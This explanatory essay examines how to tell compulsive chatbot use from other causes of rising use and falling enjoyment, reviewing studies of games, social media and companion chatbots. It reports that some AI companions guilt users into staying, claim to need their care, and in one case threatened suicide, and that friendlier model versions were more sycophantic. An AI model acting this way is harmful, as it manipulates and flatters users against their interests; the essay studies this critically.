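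Players who saw gaming as a worthwhile part of their lives tended to have higher well-being. This may be because it matters how gaming fits into a life, or because people in good spirits answer all questions favourably, including those about their hobbies. Either way, the researchers could learn very little about well-being from the number of hours played. A provider wondering about Ruth therefore has reason to ask her how the chatbot fits into her life before reading much into her 25 sessions.

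All of this concerns general well-being, which depends on much more than a game. In *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring liking by asking people about their mood while they played *PowerWash Simulator*, a game in which players clean dirt off objects with a virtual pressure washer. Prompts at the start of a session and during play produced 162,325 mood reports from 8,695 players.

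Players' mood was 0.034 points higher during play than at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain was small, but the researchers estimate that 72% of similar players experience a gain. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 minutes. If a chatbot worked the same way, several short sessions could improve someone's mood more than one long session, and a high session count wouldn't be a bad sign in itself.

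*New study reveals positive mood changes during video game play* (University of Oxford, 2024) describes a study with no comparison group, so players' moods might have improved just as much if they had read a book. The researchers call for randomised trials comparing video games with other leisure activities, and they warn that the game they studied is probably not typical of what most people play. A game about hosing down a dirty van may also attract few compulsive players.

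The more relevant question is whether the lift in mood shrinks as people play more often, and existing data could answer it. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* describes detailed logs and survey answers from 11,080 *PowerWash Simulator* players over 222 days. A researcher could test this by fitting the joint model from the previous section to each player's sessions and mood.

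The answer would describe players in general, because the 8,695 people in the mood study averaged fewer than eight sessions each, which is too few to measure one person's trend.

Researchers can also prompt people for reports during the day. Killer, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder*, prompted 29 young men and boys diagnosed with the disorder and 26 similar participants without it about stress, negative emotions, craving and gaming. Repeated craving reports measure wanting much closer to the moment it happens than a questionnaire about a typical day does. Combined with enjoyment ratings and a play log, they could show whether craving and enjoyment rise and fall together in the same person, and whether that link is weaker in people with the diagnosis.

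Ahmed and colleagues' social media study logged visits and asked participants about each one soon afterwards, but the questions concerned regret, overstaying and meaning. Every evening, participants also rated how much they regretted that day's phone use as a whole. Unlike ratings of single sessions, these evening ratings could show whether people regret the days with many visits, but they wouldn't show whether the visits had been pleasant.

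### Why troubled users may still like the app more

In these studies, people who report problems with social media generally like it as much as other people do, or more. They also tend to call it valuable. The main exception comes from File and colleagues, who found that liking declined slightly as intensity of use, rather than reported problems, increased. Everyone in their sample thought they were overdoing something.

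This doesn't refute the idea of wanting without liking, because people may get into trouble with an app partly because they enjoyed it so much to begin with. Suppose two groups of users rate their enjoyment of an app out of 10:

| | Enjoyment in January | Enjoyment in April | Sessions a week in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who develop a problem | 9 | 7 | 30 |
| Other users | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A single survey in April would show that problematic users enjoy the app one point more than other users do. It would not show that their enjoyment has fallen by two points since January while everyone else's has held steady. King and colleagues also found high initial enjoyment among the drinkers who later developed a disorder.

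The April survey would have produced the same results if the troubled users had rated the app 7 all along. The social media studies don't rule that out, so they don't show that anyone's liking has fallen relative to their wanting either.

Comparing users with the average is a bad way to find those with a problem, though a provider without a long enough record of each user might try it. In this example, a search for people who visit more than average and rate the app below average would flag nobody who has a problem, because they all rate the app above average. It would be more likely to flag someone who has to use the app for work and has never much liked it.

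## Evidence from chatbots

A chatbot trial comes closer than the social media studies to tracking wanting and liking in the same people. Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the census in age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in 2025. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

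### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

The researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to find a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The pattern goes with joking, claiming feelings, sharing personal details and showing interest in the user. Adding it while the model wrote its replies made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model colder.

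The trial tested two friendlier versions of the model, two colder ones and the unmodified model, with about 400 participants each. The versions probably differed in more than warmth. In tests at settings slightly beyond those in the trial, the model's sycophancy score was 37% at the cold end and 89% at the friendly end. Some of what people enjoyed in the friendlier versions may therefore have been flattery, as with ChatGPT's HH.

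Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was on 0–100 scales. Every Friday, they also rated how much they agreed with several statements, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers used the engaging and likeable ratings to measure liking, and agreement with the statement about sadness to measure wanting.

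### Enjoyment and sadness over the month

The main comparisons, all on 100-point scales, were:

| | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 7.4 points higher on average | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | No significant difference | Difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |
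| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |

People found the friendlier versions less engaging over time, by the 0.17 points per session mentioned earlier, and the colder ones more engaging, by 0.19. Between the first session and the twentieth, that is a fall of about 3 points and a rise of nearly 4, so slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from the colder versions. The 3-point fall is also much smaller than Ruth's, which would be 20 points on the same scale.

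The steady helpfulness ratings suggest that people grew bored with the friendlier chatbots' manner but still found them useful. Topic made more difference to helpfulness, with people who discussed personal matters finding the chatbot less and less helpful compared with people who debated policy.

Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, but most of the rise came in the last week. The conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three Fridays but ended for good on the fourth. Someone who had felt equally fond of the chatbot all month could easily report more sadness on the last Friday.

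Sadness did rise faster with the friendlier versions, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). This might reflect growing attachment. But a permanent parting would also widen any existing difference in fondness, because the fonder people are of something, the more they mind losing it for good.

Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in a healthy human relationship while attachment deepens, so falling enjoyment combined with growing sadness isn't necessarily worrying. They are concerned because participants also felt less connected to the chatbot, and less understood by it, as the weeks went on.

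Liking and wanting diverged over time, but not between versions. The moderately friendly version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, and the friendliest version did worse on both. A company that compared these versions in an ordinary A/B test would have found one clear winner and might well have released it. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model fell about halfway between the unmodified chatbot and the moderately friendly one.

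### Goodbyes, plans and wellbeing

People don't always report their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioral test. At the end of the last session, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed gave up their own time.

Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 against 36). But the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones. The rate was highest for the moderately friendly version and was also raised at the coldest end of the scale. About 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. Attachment seems an unlikely reason for saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and some people may have stayed out of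 politeness or to see how it would react.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with one of the same versions. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. This could mean that attachment grows with exposure, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and people also have more reason to be polite after a month of use.

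Participants who had used the friendlier versions also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher, after adjustment for their answers at the start. In the single-session study, friendliness made no significant difference to this rating a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. This intention is closer to a considered desire than to an urge, since someone who has found over a month that a chatbot can be good company might sensibly plan to use one again.

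The trial found no sign that the friendlier versions affected wellbeing. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated effect of friendliness on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate for social health was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect unlikely, at least from a few minutes of use a day for a month.

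Immediately after a conversation, people felt better with a friendlier version than with a colder one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded with repeated use. People who discussed personal matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The single-session study suggests that the policy group had improved while the other group stayed much the same.

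Kirk and colleagues take the lack of benefit as a warning, because people were becoming more attached to something that did them no measurable good. But use is problematic only if it causes harm, and this use caused no measurable harm. The researchers add that their participants came from the general population and that vulnerable users could fare worse.

### The four profiles

Kirk and colleagues then estimated a liking trend and a wanting trend for each participant and sorted people by the direction of each, the four-group method described earlier. The right-hand column of this table gives the shares that would be expected if the two trends were unrelated:

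| | Share of participants | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Liking fell, wanting rose | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The last group, 23.0% of participants, has the pattern that incentive-sensitization theory might lead one to look for, and the researchers describe it as showing signals of "dependency formation". But the group is smaller than one would expect if changes in wanting and liking were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants (45.2 + 23.0) and liking fell for 41.1% (18.1 + 23.0), so both would happen by chance in 0.682 × 0.411, or 28.0%, of people.

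The real group is smaller than that. People whose liking rose were more likely than others to want the chatbot more, as you'd expect of any product. The 23% also depends heavily on how many people had a rising wanting trend, which depends on that last Friday, and it includes people whose trends were close to flat. It is therefore not an estimate of how many people were becoming dependent.

The randomised comparison is much better evidence, because measurement noise and sadness on the last Friday also affected people who used the colder versions. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

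A difference of one in 23 is 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with the friendlier versions were in the group, compared with 21% of people with the colder ones. Most people in the group would probably have been in it even with a cold chatbot. The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak. The researchers got a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

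The result is stronger for the combination most like real AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed personal matters with a friendlier version and people who debated policy with a colder one. They found one extra case for every 11 people in the first group (p = 0.002), which implies rates of roughly 27% and 18% respectively.

The extra cases could come from the liking trend alone, so even this comparison doesn't show that friendliness increased wanting. Engagingness fell on average with the friendlier versions and rose with the colder ones, so liking will have fallen for more people with a friendlier version, whatever happened to their wanting. Suppose that wanting rose for 68% of people with every version, and that the two trends were unrelated. If friendliness raised the share of people with falling liking by 6 points, it would add 0.68 × 6, or about 4 points,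 to the group with both rising wanting and falling liking, which is almost the whole effect. Wanting probably contributed something, since sadness rose faster with the friendlier versions, but we can't tell how much from the number of people in the group.

### Scheduled sessions are not free return

The larger limitation is that participants in the trial didn't choose when to come back. They had one session each weekday, could miss only one a week, and earned bonuses for completing each week. Everyone had about five sessions a week throughout, so return frequency couldn't rise while enjoyment fell. The trial has the repeated ratings that Ruth's provider lacks, but no increase in use like hers, from 10 sessions to 25.

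Sadness at parting is also a doubtful measure of wanting. People can be sad when a good television series ends without wanting to watch it again. Someone who opens a chatbot 25 times a week may feel no sadness when she closes it, because she'll be back in an hour. The urges that Robinson and Berridge describe follow cues and last seconds or minutes, but the participants answered this question once a week at the end of a session.

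The Friday survey also asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems or decisions between sessions. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by combining the answers with reports of using the chatbot's information or advice. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the friendlier versions.

The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher than people who debated policy, and by the fourth week the difference was 10 points. They also scored higher on engagingness at first, but that difference disappeared over the month. This looks more like wanting without liking than the sadness result does. However, the reliance measure partly reflects how easy a conversation is to act on, and advice about a difficult boss is easier to act on than a debate about taxes.

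The researchers could have measured return directly with a fairly simple extension: leaving the chatbot running for another month, without pay or reminders, and counting who came back and how often. If people with the friendlier versions had returned more often than their last enjoyment ratings predicted, the case that wanting had grown would be much stronger.

### When people choose how much to chat

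Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies in 2025 in which people chose how much to use ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so averages could be misleading.

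The companion study, described by Fang, Liu and colleagues in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, was a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants had to use the chatbot for a few minutes each day but could continue for as long as they liked. Those who chose to use it more reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and socialised less with other people.

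The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so it can't show that using ChatGPT more made anyone lonelier. People may instead have talked to it for longer because they were lonely. An experiment in which people went without ChatGPT, described in the next section, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect.

For Ruth's provider, these studies support the modest claim that people who choose to use a chatbot heavily are more likely than others to report problems with it. This is a between-person result, like the Facebook findings. Loneliness and dependence also aren't measures of enjoyment. A dependent user may love the chatbot, so a link between heavy use and dependence doesn't show that wanting and liking have diverged.

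Three other studies followed chatbot users over time, but none both let people choose whether to return and repeatedly asked the same people how much they enjoyed using the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated how competent, useful and appropriate a chatbot was after each of five daily sessions. A new session opened at the same time each day, and people who missed one risked losing their place in the study and their bonus.

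In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used AI companions. Participants talked to a plain chatbot called Study Bot in scheduled weekly conversations for four weeks and completed a survey after each one. At first they saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted how they would see Study Bot.

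This suggests that a person's attachment to a chatbot depends partly on the person rather than the product. Ruth might have become equally attached to a rival product. If so, her provider would be wrong to blame a recent update for her 25 sessions. Alternatively, some people may give generous answers about any chatbot.

In the third study, users were free to choose whether to return, but the researchers took few measurements. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The first survey had 1,182 participants, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers conclude that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and they link this to less interaction with other people.

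Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero instead of leaving them out, which avoids one form of survivorship bias. They also adjusted statistically for the 63% who never answered the second survey, but no adjustment can recover what those people would have said. Two surveys a year apart would also miss a rise and fall that happened within a few months.

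To find out whether Ruth's pattern is common among chatbot users, researchers would need to log visits that nobody scheduled or paid for, and repeatedly ask the same users how much they enjoyed those visits. Companies already have the logs, and they could collect the ratings by adding one enjoyment question to a random sample of visits. The calculations in the earlier section suggest that 25 ratings over 125 sessions would be a reasonable start for each person.

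### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving. D3 at Harvard describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which used what the researcher Julian De Freitas calls "emotional manipulation tactics" when users said they were about to go. Some replies made users feel guilty, and others suggested they weren't free to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had people chat with a companion chatbot and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. Manipulative replies kept people talking for longer, and curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the effect. Presumably some people stayed to find out what the chatbot had been about to tell them, and others stayed to object.

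This experiment is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can increase use without increasing enjoyment. The conclusion about enjoyment is less secure than the one about longer use, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings that followed. The evidence also concerns the length of a single session, and five minutes of curiosity is very different from a sensitized urge that lasts for months.

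The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. If they did, the log would show longer sessions followed by fewer returns. Users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues similarly stay too long and then quit. A provider that tracks only return frequency would see that people were leaving but miss the manipulation.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed them into continuing to talk, said they needed the user's care and escalated the relationship without being asked. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending it.

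A user who believes that a companion needs her may keep returning out of obligation. She could enjoy the visits less and less without feeling a cue-triggered urge or acting from habit, and her log would look like Ruth's. The 16 participants can't show how common this is, since the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online. But the product can lead someone with no unusual wanting to return more often while enjoying it less.

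Companies can also take away something users like. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. People grieve for something they valued, so this is evidence of attachment to the old version, not of wanting without liking. But if those users kept coming back in the hope of finding the old personality, their sessions could hold steady or rise while their ratings fell.

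### People who say they can't stop

The descriptions that most resemble compulsive use come from people who believe they have a problem. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts by such people and found three main patterns. Some users immersed themselves in role play and fantasy worlds, some treated a chatbot as a close friend or partner, and some couldn't stop asking it questions.

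UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Posters described constant thoughts of the chatbot, distress when they tried to give it up, and harm to their jobs, education or relationships. One reported chest pain when not chatting. Only about 7% of posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment.

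These accounts include struggles to quit, which are better evidence of compulsion than regret alone. They also suggest that providers of general assistants can't assume the problem is limited to companion apps, since endless question-and-answer loops can happen with any chatbot. But people who post about addiction are self-selected, and many will have learned how to describe their experience from other posts. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* similarly notes that qualitative research on chatbots clarifies what people experience but can't show how common a problem is or that the chatbot caused it.

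Questionnaires don't settle the matter either. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many measures of AI dependence are adapted from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Some newer ones ask about craving and withdrawal but may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence (reliance on a tool to get things done). A programmer who would struggle to finish her work without a chatbot could score highly even if she never thinks about the chatbot at weekends.

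Definitions of dependence vary as much as the scales. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, covers studies that define it as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping, as a feeling of "incompleteness" without access to AI, or as spending more and more time with AI and seeing it as essential. If Ruth's new job requires her to use the chatbot, she might meet only the last definition.

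### Attachment and addiction are still unproven

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues apply stricter definitions to these claims. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the researchers examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none establishes true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead of a single path from warm feelings to disorder.

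In attachment theory, a person who has a bond with someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it often isn't enough to count as attachment. Addiction likewise requires more than reliance. The signs of problematic use are loss of control, neglect of other priorities, and continued use despite conflict and harm.

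By these standards, Kirk and colleagues didn't establish attachment or addiction either. Sadness at parting matches one of the four functions, and wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions partly matches another. The researchers set the timetable, so participants had little chance to lose control of their use.

The review has its own limits. Dolan explains that the records of the original database search had not survived, so the reviewers checked each included source against published records. They removed two sources and added one they had overlooked, and they don't claim that the final set is exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The reviewers interpreted the results instead of pooling them statistically, which is reasonable for studies of such different technologies but leaves more to their judgement.

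Addiction could still happen even though it hasn't been established. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used the companion app Replika. In that survey, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. A survey like that could include a few people in serious trouble among many who were getting some comfort, without any change in the percentages.

Wanting without liking doesn't depend on attachment either. The Reddit users caught in loops of questions may not feel any bond with the chatbot, and a happily attached user might enjoy it as much as their returns suggest. A provider that detected attachment perfectly would still need to find out whether Ruth was coming back more often than her enjoyment, her job or her own plans could explain.

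## Other causes of the same pattern, and tests that separate them

Ruth's sessions grew from 10 a week to 25 while her rating fell from 7 to 5. Even after her provider has ruled out the artefacts of averaging, that record has at least seven possible causes besides compulsion:

| Explanation | What the log and ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Useful but dull tool | Visits follow tasks and stop on days off; helpfulness stays high while enjoyment is low |
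| Novelty wearing off | Enjoyment drops in the months after joining, then levels off; visits level off or fall |
| Higher expectations | Ratings fall although the replies are as good as before, and new users still rate them highly |
| Work or social obligation | Visits follow shifts, deadlines or other people's messages |
| More notifications | Most of the extra visits come soon after an alert |
| A product change that splits visits | Session counts jump for everyone on the release date; total time barely changes |
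| A hard period in life | Use rises and mood falls at about the same time, and both later recover |

The table omits compulsion because it leaves no distinctive pattern in the logs. A compulsive user would probably visit on both working days and holidays, with or without alerts, but so might someone who is lonely or can't sleep. Causes can also combine. Novelty wearing off would explain why Ruth enjoys the chatbot less but not why she visits more, so she may also have started a new job in the same months.

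Higher expectations could explain both changes. If the chatbot improved in February, Ruth might use it for more things and also judge it by a stricter standard. To check, the provider could give her the January version back for a week. If the product has got worse since then, her rating should return to about 7. If her standards have risen, she should rate the old version below 5.

### Switching off notifications

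A provider can measure how many visits its notifications cause by withholding them from a random half of users. In an experiment in the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, 27% of people asked to install a news app with notifications said they used it at least daily, compared with 12% of those asked to install it without them.

The length of a test can change its result. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their visits fell at first but gradually recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. They were also more satisfied. Stopping after a month would have led the company to conclude that notifications increased visits, the opposite of what the full year showed.

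Many alerts also seem to make no difference to engagement. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram began choosing notifications by how much they changed people's behaviour rather than how likely people were to tap them. It sent far fewer, and engagement did not fall. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people tapped. That increase is weaker evidence, because removing the least interesting alerts would raise the share even if people's visits didn't change.

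This test can also work for one person. Suppose the provider mutes Ruth's notifications in four randomly chosen weeks out of eight, and she averages 18 sessions in the muted weeks and 25 in the others. If her weekly count normally varies with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference is $4\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$, or about 2.8, so a difference of 7 is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Alerts would then explain some of her visits, though 18 is still well above January's 10. The slow recovery on Facebook suggests that her response to a muted week may not last.

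A drop in visits with the alerts off doesn't rule out compulsion, since an alert can trigger an urge. Cheng and colleagues found that people with problematic use responded to a larger share of their notifications than others did. Ruth's response to an offer from the provider to leave the alerts off would be more informative. If she accepts and is happy with 18 sessions, the alerts were probably just interrupting her.

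A product change is easier to check. Engadget's *Facebook will send fewer 'you are now connected' Messenger reminders* (2018) complained that Facebook had forced people to download a separate Messenger app, leaving two apps competing for their attention. Someone who used to read her feed and answer a friend in one visit had to open both. If a provider releases such a change to a random half of users first, any difference in session counts between the halves comes from the change.

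### Making the service less pleasant

A provider can also run a devaluation test by making its service less pleasant for some users. Meta has run a similar test since 2013 by showing no ads to a random group of Facebook and Instagram users. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people who saw ads. The normal number of ads reduced use by only 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram.

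Goodman and colleagues, who worked for Meta in an antitrust case, also paid a random sample of users to spend less time on the two platforms. By comparing the effects of ads and payments, they estimate that ads are as costly to the average user as a tax of 70 cents a day on Facebook and 20 cents on Instagram. This method assumes that people cut back in proportion to how much the ads bother them. A compulsive user might hate the ads and stay anyway, so the method would greatly underestimate how much she minds them. To use the ad-free group as a devaluation test, Meta would also have to ask users with and without ads how pleasant they found the app.

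Even then, the test would not separate compulsive use from use of a useful but dull tool. If Ruth needs the chatbot for her job, she'll keep opening it even if it becomes tedious. Persistence can also be normal. The TikTok users worked equally hard for a grey, silent version whether or not they felt addicted.

When people may be using the app as a work tool, a better test is to remove the reason for the visit. Suppose Ruth opens the chatbot six times a day to check whether a long report is ready. The provider could offer to email her the report when it's finished. Most of her visits should then stop if they were errands, but continue if they came from an urge to open the app.

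### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined several tests in one experiment. In March and April 2020, they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds. The analysis covers 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

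The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. That group used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that.

Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a feature for setting their own daily time limit on any app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Most could "snooze" a limit when they reached it, though in some versions they first had to wait up to 20 minutes. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% at some point set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits at the end. On average, access to the feature cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes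 a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The payment is a test for what economists call habit formation, in which using something now makes people use more of it later. If past use made no difference, people would have returned to their old level as soon as the money stopped. The term covers habits triggered by a familiar context, but it could also include learning how to get more out of an app, or friendships that fade when people stop posting.

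The persistent effect isn't evidence of sensitization either, because a lasting sensitized urge should survive a three-week break and quickly bring people back to their old level of use.

Allcott and colleagues used the limits to test for self-control problems, which they define as using more than you would have chosen in advance. Someone who always does what she planned has no reason to limit her use tomorrow. A self-control problem is a gap between what people do and what they want on reflection. The researchers didn't measure how much participants liked what they used, and a participant could have enjoyed every minute on YouTube and still wanted a limit.

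### Where the 31% comes from

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. In simplified form, it is

$$x_t = a + \lambda s_t + \frac{\gamma - p}{k}, \qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is daily use in a three-week period, and $s_t$ is a running total of past use that fades at a rate set by $\rho$. The strength of habit formation is $\lambda$, the payment for each hour given up is $p$, and $a$ covers everything else. Temptation, $\gamma$, is the extra desire people feel at the moment of use but don't want to act on when they plan ahead. $\gamma$ is in dollars per hour, and $k$ converts dollars into hours.

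The estimates follow in three steps:

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so $k$ is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68.
2. Removing temptation would cut use by $\gamma/k$. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If they removed all temptation, $\gamma$ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour.
3. After the payments ended, their effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.30 and a $\lambda$ of about 1.15. At a steady level of use, each minute a day then adds $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)$, or about 0.49 minutes, to later use.

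Because of this feedback, permanently removing temptation would eventually cut use by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

So the experiment directly measured only about half of the 48 minutes. The other half depends on the model's prediction that the effect of limits will grow as old habits weaken. In the experiment, the effect instead shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments than to limits.

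The estimate also assumes that limits remove self-control problems completely and have no other effect. If they remove only part of the problem, 31% is too low, which is why the researchers call the figure conservative. But the surveys guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and some may have done so just to be cooperative, which would make 31% too high. People also shifted about half of the time they cut from the six apps to other apps on the same phone, so their total phone use fell by less.

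Other assumptions are that use falls in a straight line as its price rises, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. The participants were not typical of American adults, although weighting the sample to match national demographics increased the estimate. The study took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual.

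None of this makes the basic result doubtful. Many people used social media more than they had planned to, and they used a tool to cut down when offered one. I would trust the direction of the 31% estimate much more than its size, and it isn't evidence about chatbots, which the experiment didn't cover.

### Who wants a limit, and who would pay for one

Offering users a limit on their chatbot use can separate compulsion from several other explanations. Someone who keeps opening the chatbot against their own intentions has a reason to accept the limit. Someone who needs it for work would find the limit a hindrance, and someone who is bored with it can stop without one.

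Asking what people would pay for a restriction shows how much they want it. Allcott and colleagues asked participants to make a series of choices between keeping the limit feature for three more weeks and taking a sum of money, which started at $20 and decreased. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that a few people would actually receive what they chose. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature. About 58% would give up some money for it, and 20% would give up more than $10.

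The price someone would accept to stop using a service is harder to interpret. A compulsive user might demand a lot, but so might a contented one, or someone who would lose her job without it. The price is more informative alongside what the same person would pay to have the service restricted. Someone who demands $200 to give up a chatbot for a week, and would also pay $10 to have it restricted, values it but doesn't trust herself to limit her use.

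Testing for social obligation requires a different question. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because leaving alone would cut them off. Such a person might pay for everyone to lose the app but would pay nothing to lose it alone. If Ruth's whole team shares work through the chatbot, the provider should ask what she would want if her colleagues gave it up too.

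Someone who has learned to feel guilty about her phone might also set a limit, so wanting one doesn't prove compulsion. How she responds when she reaches the limit is better evidence. If participants had stuck strictly to their limits, they would have cut their earlier use across all apps by about 53 minutes a day. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because participants snoozed their limits. Repeatedly overriding your own limit looks like a failed attempt to cut down, although anyone may sometimes need an app for longer than expected.

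Asking users to predict their use is an easier way to test control. Participants who had no payments or limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. A provider could ask Ruth on Monday how often she expects to open the chatbot that week. If she keeps saying 10 and opening it 25 times, guilt alone wouldn't produce that gap. She is either bad at predicting or not in control, and reminding her of last week's total before she answers would help rule out bad prediction.

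But a provider can't rely on users to find the limits themselves. Allcott and colleagues note in the brief that most major platforms and devices already have such tools but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in settings menus. People who don't know they have a problem also won't look for a solution. The need for limits varies widely, and the researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They inferred these figures from the limits people chose, so the estimates depend on how well people understand their own self-control problems.

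### Two weeks without ChatGPT

A hard period in a user's life can cause the same pattern, and it is difficult to rule out from logs. If Ruth's relationship ended in February, she might talk to the chatbot more and enjoy everything less. The simplest check is to ask users about recent events, as Cheng and colleagues did with a list that included a breakup, a new job, a bereavement and an illness. But stress also strengthens urges, so a breakup could lead to compulsive use, and learning of one doesn't rule compulsive use out.

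It is hard to tell from surveys whether heavier use or lower wellbeing came first. *Living with AI Companions* links heavier chatbot use to lower wellbeing through less in-person contact, but a bad year could cause all three. Asking a random group of users to stop and comparing them with the rest avoids this problem, because hard periods should be equally common in both groups.

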